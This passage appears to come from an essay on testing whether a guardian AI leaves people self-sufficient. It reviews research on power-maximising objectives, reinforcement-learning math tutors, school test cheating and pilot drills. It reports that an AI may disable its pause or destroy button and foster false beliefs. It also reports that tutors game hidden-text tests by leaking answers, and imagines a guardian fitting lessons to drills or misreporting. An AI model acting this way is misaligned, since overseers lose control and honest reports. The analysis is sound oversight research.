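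In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and Tuyls (2025) applied a related method to coding, a setting far larger than tiny grids. They trained assistants to increase a programmer's ability to bring about the changes they want, and to hand over control when an important decision comes up. With these assistants, a simulated programmer's success rate on hard coding questions was on average 192 percent higher than with an ordinary fine-tuned assistant. The programmer had the assistant throughout, so this result too is about competence with help.

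### The pause button and the destroy button

Omohundro expected AI systems with almost any goal to protect themselves. Heitzig and Potham expect the same of an AI instructed to maximise human power, because the AI's help is part of that power. They analysed a model in which a person can attain y goals while the AI is running and a smaller number, x, while it is paused or destroyed. The AI can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. A working button itself adds to the person's power, since it gives them one more thing they can bring about.

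The AI will usually disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. In an example from the 2025 paper, the person can attain 100 goals with the AI's help. If the AI estimates a 1 percent chance at each step that the person will use the button, it never leaves the button enabled. If it estimates a 0.1 percent chance, it leaves the button enabled only when the person could attain at least about 92 goals alone.

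Pausing does less harm because the person can reverse it. When x and y are both large and close together, the AI prefers a working pause button to none if roughly

p · γ · (y − x) < 1.

Here p is the probability that the person has the AI paused at any given step, and γ, which is slightly below 1, sets how much weight the AI gives the future. The term y − x is the person's dependence, counted in goals. The more a person depends on the AI, the less pausing it will tolerate. The table applies the exact equations behind this rule to a person who can attain 100 goals with the AI, with γ at 0.99.

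| Goals the person can attain alone | The AI keeps the pause button if it expects to be paused less than |
|---|---|
| 90 | 9% of the time |
| 50 | 1% of the time |
| 10 | 0.1% of the time |

The 2025 paper was more reassuring. It reported that with a 1 percent probability each of pausing and destruction, the AI would disable both buttons only if the person could attain about one goal alone. Under the 2026 equations, that threshold is about 49 goals.

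The model treats p as fixed, but p would probably fall as people became more dependent. The AI might then leave the button enabled because it expects almost nobody to press it.

The objective doesn't reward the AI for people being helpless without it. The possibility of being paused even gives the AI some reason to train them, since their power during a pause counts towards the long-term score. But if the AI disables the button, it expects no pauses and loses this reason to train people.

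### Making the AI assume that it will fail

Heitzig and Potham saw the problem of dependence and proposed that designers force the AI to plan as if there were a small probability that it will start acting at random or even working to reduce human power. Their appendix gives two versions of this proposal.

In the milder version, the AI must assume that at each step it may stop working, temporarily or for good. The probability of this has to exceed 1 − γ, which is 1 percent per step if γ is 0.99. The threshold is lower for a more far-sighted AI. If a step is one day, and the AI gives human power 30 years from now half the weight of power today, the threshold is about one in 16,000 per day. The AI must then assume that it will break down within 43 years on average.

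In the harsher version, the AI must assume that it may become permanently corrupted. The calculation reverses the sign of human power after the corruption, so the AI plans for a later self that will try to make people as powerless as possible. It would then have reason to limit what that later self could do, perhaps by leaving people a working destroy button.

The milder version changes the comparison between the two people with 16 goals each. The table shows their long-term power in bits, in the formula's simplest setting, for different shares of time the AI must assume it will be out of action. The last column shows the result if the AI instead skips the lessons and uses its time to make a seventeenth goal attainable with its help.

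| Assumed time out of action | 2 goals alone | 8 goals alone | 2 goals alone, 17 with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.09 |
| 1% | 3.90 | 3.99 | 3.98 |
| 10% | 3.23 | 3.86 | 3.28 |

At 10 percent, teaching the person to attain six more goals alone is clearly the best use of the AI's time. At 1 percent, it is worth about as much as one extra service. The repair therefore gives the AI only a weak reason to teach unless the assumed failure is fairly common. Heitzig and Potham also seem to have become more cautious about the repair. In 2025 they wrote that the assumption of breakdown "will prevent" policies that make people depend too much on the AI, and in 2026 they wrote that it "should". They haven't published a test of the repair.

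### What the repair leaves open

The papers don't specify who should choose the assumed probability of failure. If the AI is allowed to use its own estimate, an overconfident guardian will enter one in a million, as in the calculation of lives saved and lost, and the repair will do almost nothing. If overseers set the number, the AI has to plan with a figure it may consider wrong. A probability that is too low leaves people untrained, and one that is too high could make the AI withhold help they need.

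The designers also have to decide which services stop in the AI's model when the AI fails. If pumps and weather forecasts keep working in the model, people will seem to need little training.

Even with a well-chosen probability, the AI can only estimate how people would manage without it. The figures of 2 and 8 goals would come from its model of human behaviour. Suppose that model learns from the hundred-household water drill, in which hidden support raised the successes from 30 to 95. The AI would wrongly conclude that nearly everyone could cope with a breakdown, so it would have little reason to teach them, even though it was following its objective correctly.

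Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that faults in training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, and with it "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. They call for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that the power measure is a safe objective by itself, and they note that their results hold for real people only as far as the robot's model of them is accurate. They also announce a companion paper on how an AI that maximises people's ability to attain goals could game the choice of which goals count. A guardian with any say in that choice might add many goals that people can easily attain alone, which would make them look more independent without teaching them anything.

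Honesty isn't part of the objective either. Heitzig and Potham describe a game in which two people do better if each wrongly expects the other not to cooperate. The AI might encourage this mistake because it raises the total score. They suggest adding a penalty for this kind of deception. Without that penalty, the AI has no direct reason under the objective to tell examiners that it helped during a drill.

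Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a way for outside observers to check how much power people keep. Observers can use records of people using the AI to estimate how often people attain their goals and how often they would do so by chance, then compare the two rates. This could reveal that an assistant had stopped being useful. But the records only cover people using the AI, so they can't show what people would manage without it.

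## AI tutors that give away the answer

Heitzig and Potham's formula rewards an AI for what people can do while it is helping them. Researchers at ETH Zurich have trained small AI tutors on something closer to the self-sufficiency mandate, a reward for what a student can do after the lesson. The tutors are language models that teach mathematics by text chat. They are trained by reinforcement learning, in which they try many ways of running a lesson and the higher-scoring ways become more likely. People don't depend on these tutors for survival, as they would on a guardian, and there is no sign that the tutors have plans of their own. But the researchers could change the reward, retrain the tutor and count how often it did the student's work, which nobody can do with a guardian.

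### A retest on the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, built a tutor known in later papers as TutorRL. It teaches a second language model, which doesn't change during training. Each lesson covers one problem that the student model usually gets wrong. After a conversation of up to 16 turns, the student model tries the same problem several times, and the share of correct answers is the main part of the tutor's reward.

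The student model still has the whole conversation in view during this retest. If the tutor has stated the answer, the student only has to copy it. To discourage this, other language models act as judges. They read the conversation and reject it if the tutor gave away the solution or helped badly. The reward is then

r = s − λ if any judge rejects the lesson, and r = s otherwise,

where s is the share of correct answers and λ is a penalty that the designers choose.

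Suppose telling the answer raises s to 1, while hints raise it only to 0.6. If the judges notice every giveaway, telling scores 1 − λ, so hints score higher once λ is above 0.4. If the judges notice only half of the giveaways, the average penalty is halved, and λ has to be above 0.8. A penalty that is large enough when judges notice every giveaway can therefore be too small when they miss some.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors with different penalties and tried them on 500 new problems.

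| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Lessons that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the share of giveaways and produced the highest success rate in the table. Tutors with a low penalty also broke problems into fragments as easy as 2 + 3, even when instructed not to. An authority that looked only at the success rate would pick the tutor that taught least, just as hidden support produced the best record in the household water drill. Unlike that support, the tutor's help was visible to anyone who read the conversations.

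### A test with the tutor's words removed

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) takes its title from an older term in research on teaching. A student who gets too little help is stuck, while one who gets too much learns nothing because the tutor did the work. The paper's training method, EDUARDO, changes the test by retesting the student on a different problem and hiding everything the tutor said.

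They first made 8,671 pairs of problems. The two problems in a pair need the same method but have different numbers or a different story. In one pair, the lesson problem is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, and the test problem is to find the same sum for 34,034, which is 50, so memorising the lesson's answer doesn't help a student on the test.

Before any lesson, the student model tries the test problem 16 times without help. Across the set, it succeeds a little more than a quarter of the time. The tutor then teaches the other problem, without seeing the test problem or receiving a solution to the one it teaches. As a small withdrawal test, the program then replaces each of the tutor's messages with a placeholder, leaving only the student's own writing, and the student model tries the test problem another 16 times.

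The tutor's reward depends on the normalised learning gain:

Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before) if the student improves, and Δ = after − before if not.

Here "before" and "after" are the shares of correct attempts. A student who improves from 4 correct attempts out of 16 to 8 has a gain of 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. Improving from 10 to 12 is also a gain of one third, because it closes the same fraction of the distance to a perfect score. A fall from 4 to 2 counts as −0.125.

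The student takes the first test before the lesson, so the tutor can't make improvement easier by first making the student worse, as a guardian rewarded for yearly progress could.

Macina and colleagues added two conditions on the lesson itself, which they call gates. Everything the tutor states must be correct, and the tutor must not hand over the solution. A judge model votes three times on each condition. If the lesson fails either one, the reward is −0.2 no matter how much the student learned. A tutor fails the second gate by naming the key method before the student has tried anything, even in the form of a question.

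### Giving away the answer when it no longer pays

The researchers then trained their smallest tutor, a 4-billion-parameter model, several more times, leaving out one part of the design each time. They tested every version the same way, on 494 new problems with the tutor's words hidden.

| Version of the design | Student's learning gain | Lessons that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.25 | 31% |
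| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% |
| Without the new test problem | 0.23 | 47% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% |

(The 13 percent is unreliable. That tutor often ran over its length limit and sent the student an empty message, which can't give anything away.)

Without the gates, the tutor still gave away the solution in 61 percent of lessons, even though the new test had removed the advantage of doing so. Its student gained about as much as before, since the difference between 0.25 and 0.23 is well within the margin of error.

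Macina and colleagues conclude that a behaviour is not unlearned if it carries no penalty. Language models start with a strong habit of giving direct answers, because most of their earlier training rewarded it. Reinforcement learning weakens a habit only if lessons that contain it score lower than lessons that don't. Here the student model gained about 0.24 whether it worked out the solution or copied it, so giving away the answer did not lower the tutor's score.

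This matters for a mandate because an honest withdrawal test might not be enough. The test would remove the reward for hidden support, but a guardian used to doing things for people might keep doing them unless the habit lowered its score or broke a rule.

If the student does equally well alone, the tutor has met the purpose of the test, and giving away the answer did this student model no measurable harm. But the measured gain was a poor guide to teaching quality. Two other tutors gave away the solution in 83 and 93 percent of lessons and still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, while every competent tutor produced a gain between 0.19 and 0.29. Macina and colleagues think that much of the gain came from the student model's own attempts. On a separate set of tutoring conversations, an automatic scorer rated the complete version's replies above those of human teachers 78 percent of the time,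 against 65 percent for the version without gates. These ratings reflect style and method and don't directly measure learning, so tests with human students are needed to settle whether giving away the answer does harm.

The gates were only partly effective. The small tutor still gave away the solution in almost a third of its lessons, and the largest, with 27 billion parameters, did so in 9 percent, the same rate as before training. The comparison uses only one training run per version, so it is better evidence of which behaviour each part affects than of whether every part is necessary.

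The tutors also found ways around the hidden text. During development, some stated the answer and then asked the student to repeat it. This put the tutor's words into the student's own messages, which stayed visible in the test. Others sent messages with almost no content and were credited with the gain that the student would have made anyway. The researchers checked for such tricks by reading conversations and having a separate judge model estimate how much of the work the student had done. A guardian could do something similar by dictating notes to volunteers before a drill in which examiners confiscate its manuals but let the volunteers keep their notes.

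Designers can also reward a tutor for the lesson itself, without testing the student later. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a tutor this way. A judge model read each finished conversation and scored it on eight points, including accuracy, emotional support and how well the tutor avoided giving away the answer. The score on that last point rose from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100. Training can therefore improve a tutor's conduct, but this reward depends on how the lesson looks to the judge, not on what the student can do the next day. A mandate that rewarded hours of approved instruction would have the same weakness.

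### Why the tutor stopped setting independent work

Training cut the largest EDUARDO tutor's explanations, which the gates penalised, from 18.5 to 3.9 percent of its moves. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0 to 21.8 percent, although the reward included nothing for them. Most teachers would be pleased with both changes, but the tutor also stopped asking the student to work alone, a move that fell to 0.0 percent.

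Good teachers withdraw their help gradually, which education researchers call fading. A student who has to work alone may struggle with the present problem but do better on later ones. In EDUARDO, each lesson covered one problem, and nothing the student did after the test affected the reward. Training therefore stopped the tutor from setting independent work, because it worsened results within the lesson and its benefits came later.

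The same thing could happen under a mandate with short review periods. Suppose a guardian can either coach a town's volunteers for the next drill or let them take over the waterworks. Taking over leads to mistakes at first but makes the volunteers more capable later. The table gives invented drill scores for both choices.

| Year | Coaching for the drill | Handing over the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
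| 1 | 70 | 50 |
| 2 | 70 | 65 |
| 3 | 70 | 85 |
| 4 | 70 | 90 |
| 5 | 70 | 90 |

If the authority judges the guardian on its average score over three years, coaching scores higher than handing over, at 70 to about 67. Over four years, handing over scores higher, at 72.5 to 70. If the authority counts only the final year's score, three years is already long enough for handing over to score higher.

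Unlike the tutor, which never taught the same student twice, a guardian could plan beyond its next review because it expects to be there for the one after. But planning ahead won't help a guardian if the authority replaces it whenever a yearly score falls below 60. Under that rule, a guardian that hands over the waterworks loses its job in the first year, and its successor will probably choose coaching.

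### Students who press for the answer

The students in these experiments were cooperative, but real students often just want the answer. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) tested what happens when a student keeps pressing for it. They gave each tutor the correct solution to a school mathematics problem and told it to guide the student without revealing the solution.

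When prepared messages kept pressing for the answer, the most resistant of the small open models in the comparison gave it away about 40 percent of the time. TutorRL gave it away 75 percent of the time, the same rate as the model it was trained from, although it held out for more turns. A student model specially trained to get answers raised TutorRL's rate to 83 percent. The rate was only 17 percent when an ordinary language model played the pushy student, mainly because that student kept solving the problem itself. Testing with a student that doesn't push very hard can therefore make a tutor look much more resistant than it is.

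Simple precautions helped a good deal. When Zhao and colleagues had one mid-sized model reason about its teaching before each reply, the rate at which it gave away answers to the specially trained student fell from 70 to 3 percent. With the same precaution, a weaker model's rate fell only from 82 to 38 percent. GPT-5, the only leading commercial model they tested, resisted much better than the small models, though its hints sometimes made the answer too obvious. A guardian would presumably be even better at following an instruction to withhold help.

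During a drill, when the people asking are cold and thirsty, it is harder to decide whether the AI should follow that instruction. Much of the pressure for hidden support could come from the people who are supposed to become independent.

### What happened to students in a Turkish school

The most serious limit of the tutoring results so far is that they all come from simulated students. The student model doesn't learn as a person does. A lesson changes only the text in its context, and it can't get bored, forget the method by the following week or lose the will to try. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated their tutor with real students, and Macina and colleagues note that language models lack the memory limits and feelings of human learners.

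*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, across three year groups and four 90-minute sessions. The researchers randomly assigned three conditions for practising mathematics: an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, a tutor version that gave hints and held back the answer, and no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

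The table sets the result of the students without AI at 100.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 148 | 83 |
| Tutor version | 227 | about 100 |

Students with ordinary GPT-4 got 48 percent more practice problems right than students who had no AI, but did 17 percent worse in the exam, which they took without AI. Ranking the groups by practice scores would have put the GPT-4 students well ahead, even though they had learned less. The tutor version prevented nearly all of this harm. Its users did more than twice as well in practice as the students who had no AI, but no better in the exam.

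Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, reported that the students who used AI, including the high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned. If an inspector asked a guardian AI's pupils how well they could cope without it, they might answer sincerely but make the same mistake.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and four sessions in one school are limited evidence for predictions about a whole society. But the experiment shows that practice scores can rise while exam scores fall, even when the AI has no reason to keep anyone dependent.

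### When the AI disappears without warning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with a more abrupt withdrawal. The 1,222 participants, all adults in the United States, solved fraction problems or answered questions about a text. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions. The sidebar disappeared without warning before the last three questions, which everyone worked on alone. Participants could skip any question without penalty.

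| Experiment | Correct: had used AI | Correct: no AI | Skipped: had used AI | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In every experiment, the people who had used AI did worse once it was gone. They also skipped more questions, although in the second experiment that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

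Part of the large gap in the first experiment may come from a flaw in its design. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions at all. But participants with the AI could pass by copying the AI's answers, so the filter didn't test their own ability, and far more of them stayed in the sample. For the second experiment, the researchers screened both groups with a short test taken without AI, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

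How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and those people got 65 percent of the final questions right. Those who had asked for hints or explanations got 76 percent, about the same as the people who never had an AI. People chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of person who asks for answers, though the groups had similar scores on the first short test.

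The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the final questions came immediately after participants lost access to the AI. Nobody knows whether the effect would have worn off by the next morning, or how much larger it might be after years of use. Participants also lost nothing by giving up, whereas a household without water has a strong reason to keep trying. Still, a guardian AI would probably also fail without warning, and a drill that people have prepared for won't show how many would give up in a real failure.

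Hints did much less damage than answers in both the Turkish school and the fraction experiment, but they didn't leave people clearly better at working alone than ordinary practice did in either case. A guardian that offered only hints might avoid making people more dependent, but the mandate requires it to make them more capable.

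## School tests and airline drills that can be prepared for in advance

Schools and airlines test people on skills they will need later, when no examiner is present. Teachers and instructors often know in advance what the test will contain. Scores can then rise while ability improves much less or not at all, which education researchers call score inflation. American researchers began studying the problem in the late 1980s, after a series of reports by J. J. Cannell claimed that almost every state described its students as above average. Given Goodhart's law, we should expect some inflation wherever scores have consequences. In schools, researchers could measure the inflation by giving students a second test that nobody had prepared them for.

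### A district that replaced its test

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied third-grade students in a large, poor urban district in the United States. The district published each school's results, so schools were under pressure to do well. Until 1986 it used a commercial multiple-choice test that the researchers called Test C. In 1987 it switched to a similar one, Test B.

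Both tests report results as grade equivalents. A third-grader at the national midpoint in spring scores 3.7, and each 0.1 stands for one month of schooling. In 1986 the median school scored 4.25 in mathematics on Test C. A year later it scored 3.7 on Test B, about half a school year lower. Scores then climbed again and reached 4.3 by 1990.

The fall in 1987 doesn't prove that the earlier scores were inflated, because Test B also compared students with a more recent and stronger national sample. Koretz and colleagues therefore gave the old test, Test C, to 840 students in 36 schools in 1990. The median school scored 3.83, four months below the 1986 result on the identical test. After they updated the scoring to match Test B's, the median was 3.7, six months below the district's own 1990 result.

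To check whether students hadn't tried because the test didn't count, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. This test didn't count either, but the scores were within a month of the official ones. The mix of students in the schools had also changed little on average.

Some schools had much larger gaps, and one scored more than three years lower on Test C than on Test B. The highest school median was 8.4 on Test B and 5.1 on Test C, though part of that difference arises because Test B's scale stretches at the top.

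The reading results were less consistent. Scores fell by eight months when the test changed and never really recovered, but in 1990 the median school did about as well on Test C as on Test B. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that the district and the tests are unidentified, which makes the result hard for others to check. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality because the districts feared political damage, and one district pulled out weeks before the testing anyway. When the people being audited can refuse, the audit may never reach the worst cases.

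### Gains in Texas on two tests

In Texas, students had to pass a state test to graduate from high school, and the results were also used to evaluate teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared these gains with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that is given to samples of students across the country and doesn't affect anyone's job or diploma.

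Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth-graders' reading scores on the national assessment rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white students and 0.15 for students of colour. On the state test, the gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 across groups. A gain of 0.15 would move an average student from the 50th percentile of the earlier group to about the 56th, and a gain of 0.49 would move that student to about the 69th.

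Texas students had improved, but in reading the whole country had improved by about as much. Fourth-grade mathematics was an exception, where Texas gained clearly more than the nation on the national assessment. Its gains on the state test were even larger.

The gap between white and black students also shrank on the state test but widened slightly on the national assessment, where it ended up about twice as large. Officials who relied on the state test could have underestimated how much extra help black students needed.

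Klein and colleagues made this statewide comparison to follow up an odd result from 1997, when they gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Across individual students, the correlation between the state mathematics test and a different mathematics test was 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Across school averages it was 0.02. Averages usually agree better than individual scores, because students' good and bad days cancel out, and the other tests followed this pattern. In these schools, a school's average on the state test did not predict its average on the other mathematics test. This could happen if some schools coached much harder than others. The 20 schools weren't a representative sample, and the researchers were reluctant to generalise from them.

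Klein and colleagues also did not claim to know why the state and national gains differed. They thought narrow preparation for the state test was a plausible cause, but the tests may also cover somewhat different skills. Another team at RAND, the research institute where Klein worked, had recently praised Texas's results on the national assessment, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the seeming conflict. That team compared Texas with other states after allowing for students' backgrounds, whereas Klein and colleagues compared gains on two tests within Texas. Texas could therefore have had both better schools than similar states and inflated scores on its state test.

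### Narrowed content, coaching and altered answers

Teachers can narrow their lessons by dropping whatever the test leaves out. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* by a co-author of the 1991 study, reports that when tests covered only simple skills, teachers didn't spend time on harder ones. Students taught this way do learn, but only part of the subject.

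Coaching to the format means teaching students to handle one type of question. A student might learn to add fractions when given four possible answers but be unable to do it without them. Koretz and colleagues wrote a test that matched the content of Test B but used open-ended questions and questions with several right answers. To allow for the harder format, they calibrated it on students in two other districts. The district's students still scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than on Test B. Since both tests covered the same topics, coaching to the format is a more natural explanation for this gap than narrowed content.

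Teachers can also alter the answers, which requires no learning at all. Different retests expose the three practices.

| Practice | What students learn | Retest that would lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed content | Part of the subject | Other topics, same type of question |
| Coaching to the format | How to answer one type of question | Same topics, another type of question |
| Altered answers | Nothing | Same type of test, with outsiders in charge |

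Narrowing and coaching are usually legal, and a teacher can do both while sincerely believing that they help. Altering answers is fraud, so researchers have to look for traces of it.

### How two economists detected cheating by teachers

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) examined Chicago students' answers on a multiple-choice test taken in grades three to seven between 1993 and 2000. They looked for classes with two signs of cheating by a teacher or administrator.

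One sign is a large gain that doesn't last. If a teacher corrects the answer sheets, the students know no more than before, and their scores will stall or fall the following year. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class by its gain in each year, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated

score = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

A class that ranks at 0.98 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.77 out of a possible 2. If its students instead rank at 0.60 in the second year, as they might after a year with a gifted teacher, the class scores only 1.12.

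The other sign of cheating is an odd pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of questions for many students, which leaves a block of identical answers. A class may also get hard questions right while missing easy ones.

Suspicious answers and unusual score changes can each appear by chance, but in most classes the two are almost unrelated. Among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with unusual score changes rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt treated this excess as cheating and estimated that it affected between 3.4 and 5.6 percent of classes each year, depending on the cut-offs they used.

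The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses many cases. When the researchers tested it by changing six answers for half of a class, it caught fewer than 60 percent of cases. When they changed three answers for a quarter of the class, it caught 4 percent.

In 2002, Chicago let them check their suspicions. A few weeks after the official test, more than 100 classes took another test under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The table shows reading gains since the previous year, in test points. The citywide average gain on the official test was 14.3 points.

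| Classes | Gain on the official test | Gain on the controlled retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gain | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers, no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The second row most closely matches hollow compliance. These classes did slightly better than average on the official test, so nobody had a reason to worry about them, but their students had learned only about half as much as students in a typical class.

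Cheating also increased when low scores brought penalties. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their students reached the national norm in reading, and it soon began to hold back students who failed to meet a minimum standard. Cheating then rose sharply in low-scoring classes but not in average or high-scoring ones, which were unlikely to be penalized. Cheating was also more common when it was easier. Teachers who supervised their own students during the test were about 50 percent more likely to cheat. In mixed-grade classes, where a teacher would have needed two sets of answers, cheating was 65 percent less common.

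### When teaching to the test does no harm

Supporters of high-stakes tests reply that teaching to a test is desirable if the test covers what students ought to know. They are right about some tests, such as a typing test, where preparing means practising typing and there is no easier way to pass.

Whether a test score is a fair measure of ability depends heavily on how the examiners choose the questions. The grid operators described earlier learned only the forty faults on their exam. If the grid can develop 1,000 different faults, they score 100 percent but can handle only 4 percent of the possible faults. If the examiners instead drew 40 faults at random for each exam, the same operators would average about 4 percent. They would have to learn about 900 faults to average 90 percent, so their score would fairly reflect their ability.

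It isn't enough for a test to have broad coverage on paper. Texas intended its test to be comprehensive and to measure problem-solving, and it wrote new questions every year. But it published the old questions, and the new ones closely resembled them in wording, layout and topic, so teachers could prepare students for the type of question. The reply holds only if examiners also vary the form of the questions and teachers have no access to the answers.

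The national assessment comes closer to this. Each student answers only a sample of the questions, so the whole group covers far more material than any one student could in the time. The tradeoff is that the assessment gives no scores for individual students or schools. Examiners could use the same method to find out how well a region would cope without its guardian, but not which households need more training.

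Random sampling also requires a reasonably complete list of what might happen. Nobody has a list of everything that could go wrong after the loss of a guardian AI, and the most serious failures may be ones nobody has thought of.

A guardian that writes both the lessons and the drills could fit the lessons to the next drill without altering any answers or breaking a rule. In Texas and Chicago, outsiders could check the official result against another test or another set of examiners. If the guardian designs every test, outsiders will have nothing to check its results against.

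The statistical traces would probably disappear as well. Jacob and Levitt's method depends on clumsy cheating and on gains that fade when students change teachers. They note that the gains might last if the next teacher cheated too. A guardian would teach the same people every year and could give them the same hidden support in every drill, so the gains would never fade.

### Pilots who knew which emergency was coming

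Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators and must show an examiner that they can handle them. These checks have traditionally followed standard scenarios. This is fair because every pilot faces the same task, but it also means that experienced pilots know roughly what will happen and when.

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams studied the effect of this predictability in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes the experiment. In a realistic simulator, eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots all responded correctly to emergencies presented as they had practised them in training. The researchers then presented the same emergencies in circumstances that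 differed from training, and the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

This small experiment can't provide a reliable estimate of how often airline pilots in general would fail in a surprise emergency. Even with eighteen correct responses out of eighteen, the true failure rate could be as high as about 15 percent, and all the pilots flew the same type of aircraft.

The simulator may also have made the unexpected emergencies easier than real ones, because pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* distinguishes startle, which the researchers tried to produce with sudden, loud or immediately threatening events, from surprise, which they tried to produce with events that were rare or hard to explain. They included more of the surprising events because they expected to have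 trouble surprising enough pilots.

### What an announced drill leaves out

Before pilots can carry out an emergency procedure, they have to notice that something is wrong and work out what it is. In an announced drill, they know both in advance. Geven pointed out that recognising an emergency in its many forms is a skill people don't automatically have, and that ordinary drills give them no practice at it.

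Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crew has an 80 percent chance of noticing a problem in time, then a 70 percent chance of diagnosing it correctly, and finally a 98 percent chance of carrying out the right procedure. Its chance of success in a real emergency is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.98, or about 55 percent. An announced drill tests only the procedure, so the crew scores 98 percent. More such drills might raise that score to 100 percent, but they would improve the crew's chance in a real emergency by only about one percentage point. Training that raised correct diagnosis from 70 to 90 percent would improve that chance by almost 16 points and leave the drill score unchanged.

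Two accidents in 2009 drew attention to this part of the task. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and pilots normally recover by lowering the nose. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* describes how the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 instead pulled back on the controls and overrode the automatic safety system before the aircraft crashed in New York State. According to Vector's *Startle!* (2017), an article from New Zealand's aviation regulator, the crew of Air France Flight 447 failed to understand a temporary disagreement between their airspeed readings, which had disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic.

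Predictable drills still have value. Pilots can't carry out a procedure they have never learned, and flying has become very safe. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* puts fatal accidents at 40 per million flights in 1959 and 0.14 per million in a recent five-year period, though better aircraft surely account for part of that. Casner advised practising emergencies in more than one way and sometimes taking people by surprise.

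### Changes in stall and surprise training

American regulators moved in the same direction. Michael Huerta, who led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said proposed rules would make pilots show their skills in real scenarios instead of recovering from a "highly choreographed event", the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The proposals also required first officers to hold the full airline licence and to complete more training to get it.

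Simulators had to change too. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, an FAA study, describes the standard model supplied with a Boeing 737 simulator. Its designers concentrated on the approach to a stall, up to the point where the control column shakes as a warning. Past that point, the model behaved like a perfectly symmetrical aircraft whose nose mostly moved up or down. Real aircraft can also roll to one side in a stall, so pilots who practised full stalls on this model would have faced an easier problem.

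A new American requirement for stall training had a compliance date of March 12, 2019. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, simulators used for full stalls must now model flight with the wings at a steep angle to the airflow, and test pilots who have stalled the same aircraft or a similar one must judge whether the model is realistic. Simulators without these changes can be used only to practise the approach to a stall. One obstacle was that manufacturers often lacked data on how their aircraft behave in a full stall.

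It is harder to write a rule that requires surprise in training. A review for the UK Civil Aviation Authority found growing use of training that builds general competences, because pilots can't rehearse every event that might occur in a modern cockpit. It also found that nobody knew how widely airlines had adopted the best methods. The FAA was still funding work on the question when *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the research.

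For people who live under a guardian AI, noticing a failure could be the hardest part of dealing with it. The guardian would normally watch the water supply and the power grid, so people would get little practice at spotting trouble themselves. A drill that begins by announcing that the guardian is offline wouldn't test this skill. A real failure might be partial, like the faulty airspeed readings on the Air France flight. The guardian might go on reporting that the water is safe after its sensors have failed, and people would have to realise that the reports were wrong before they could use their training.

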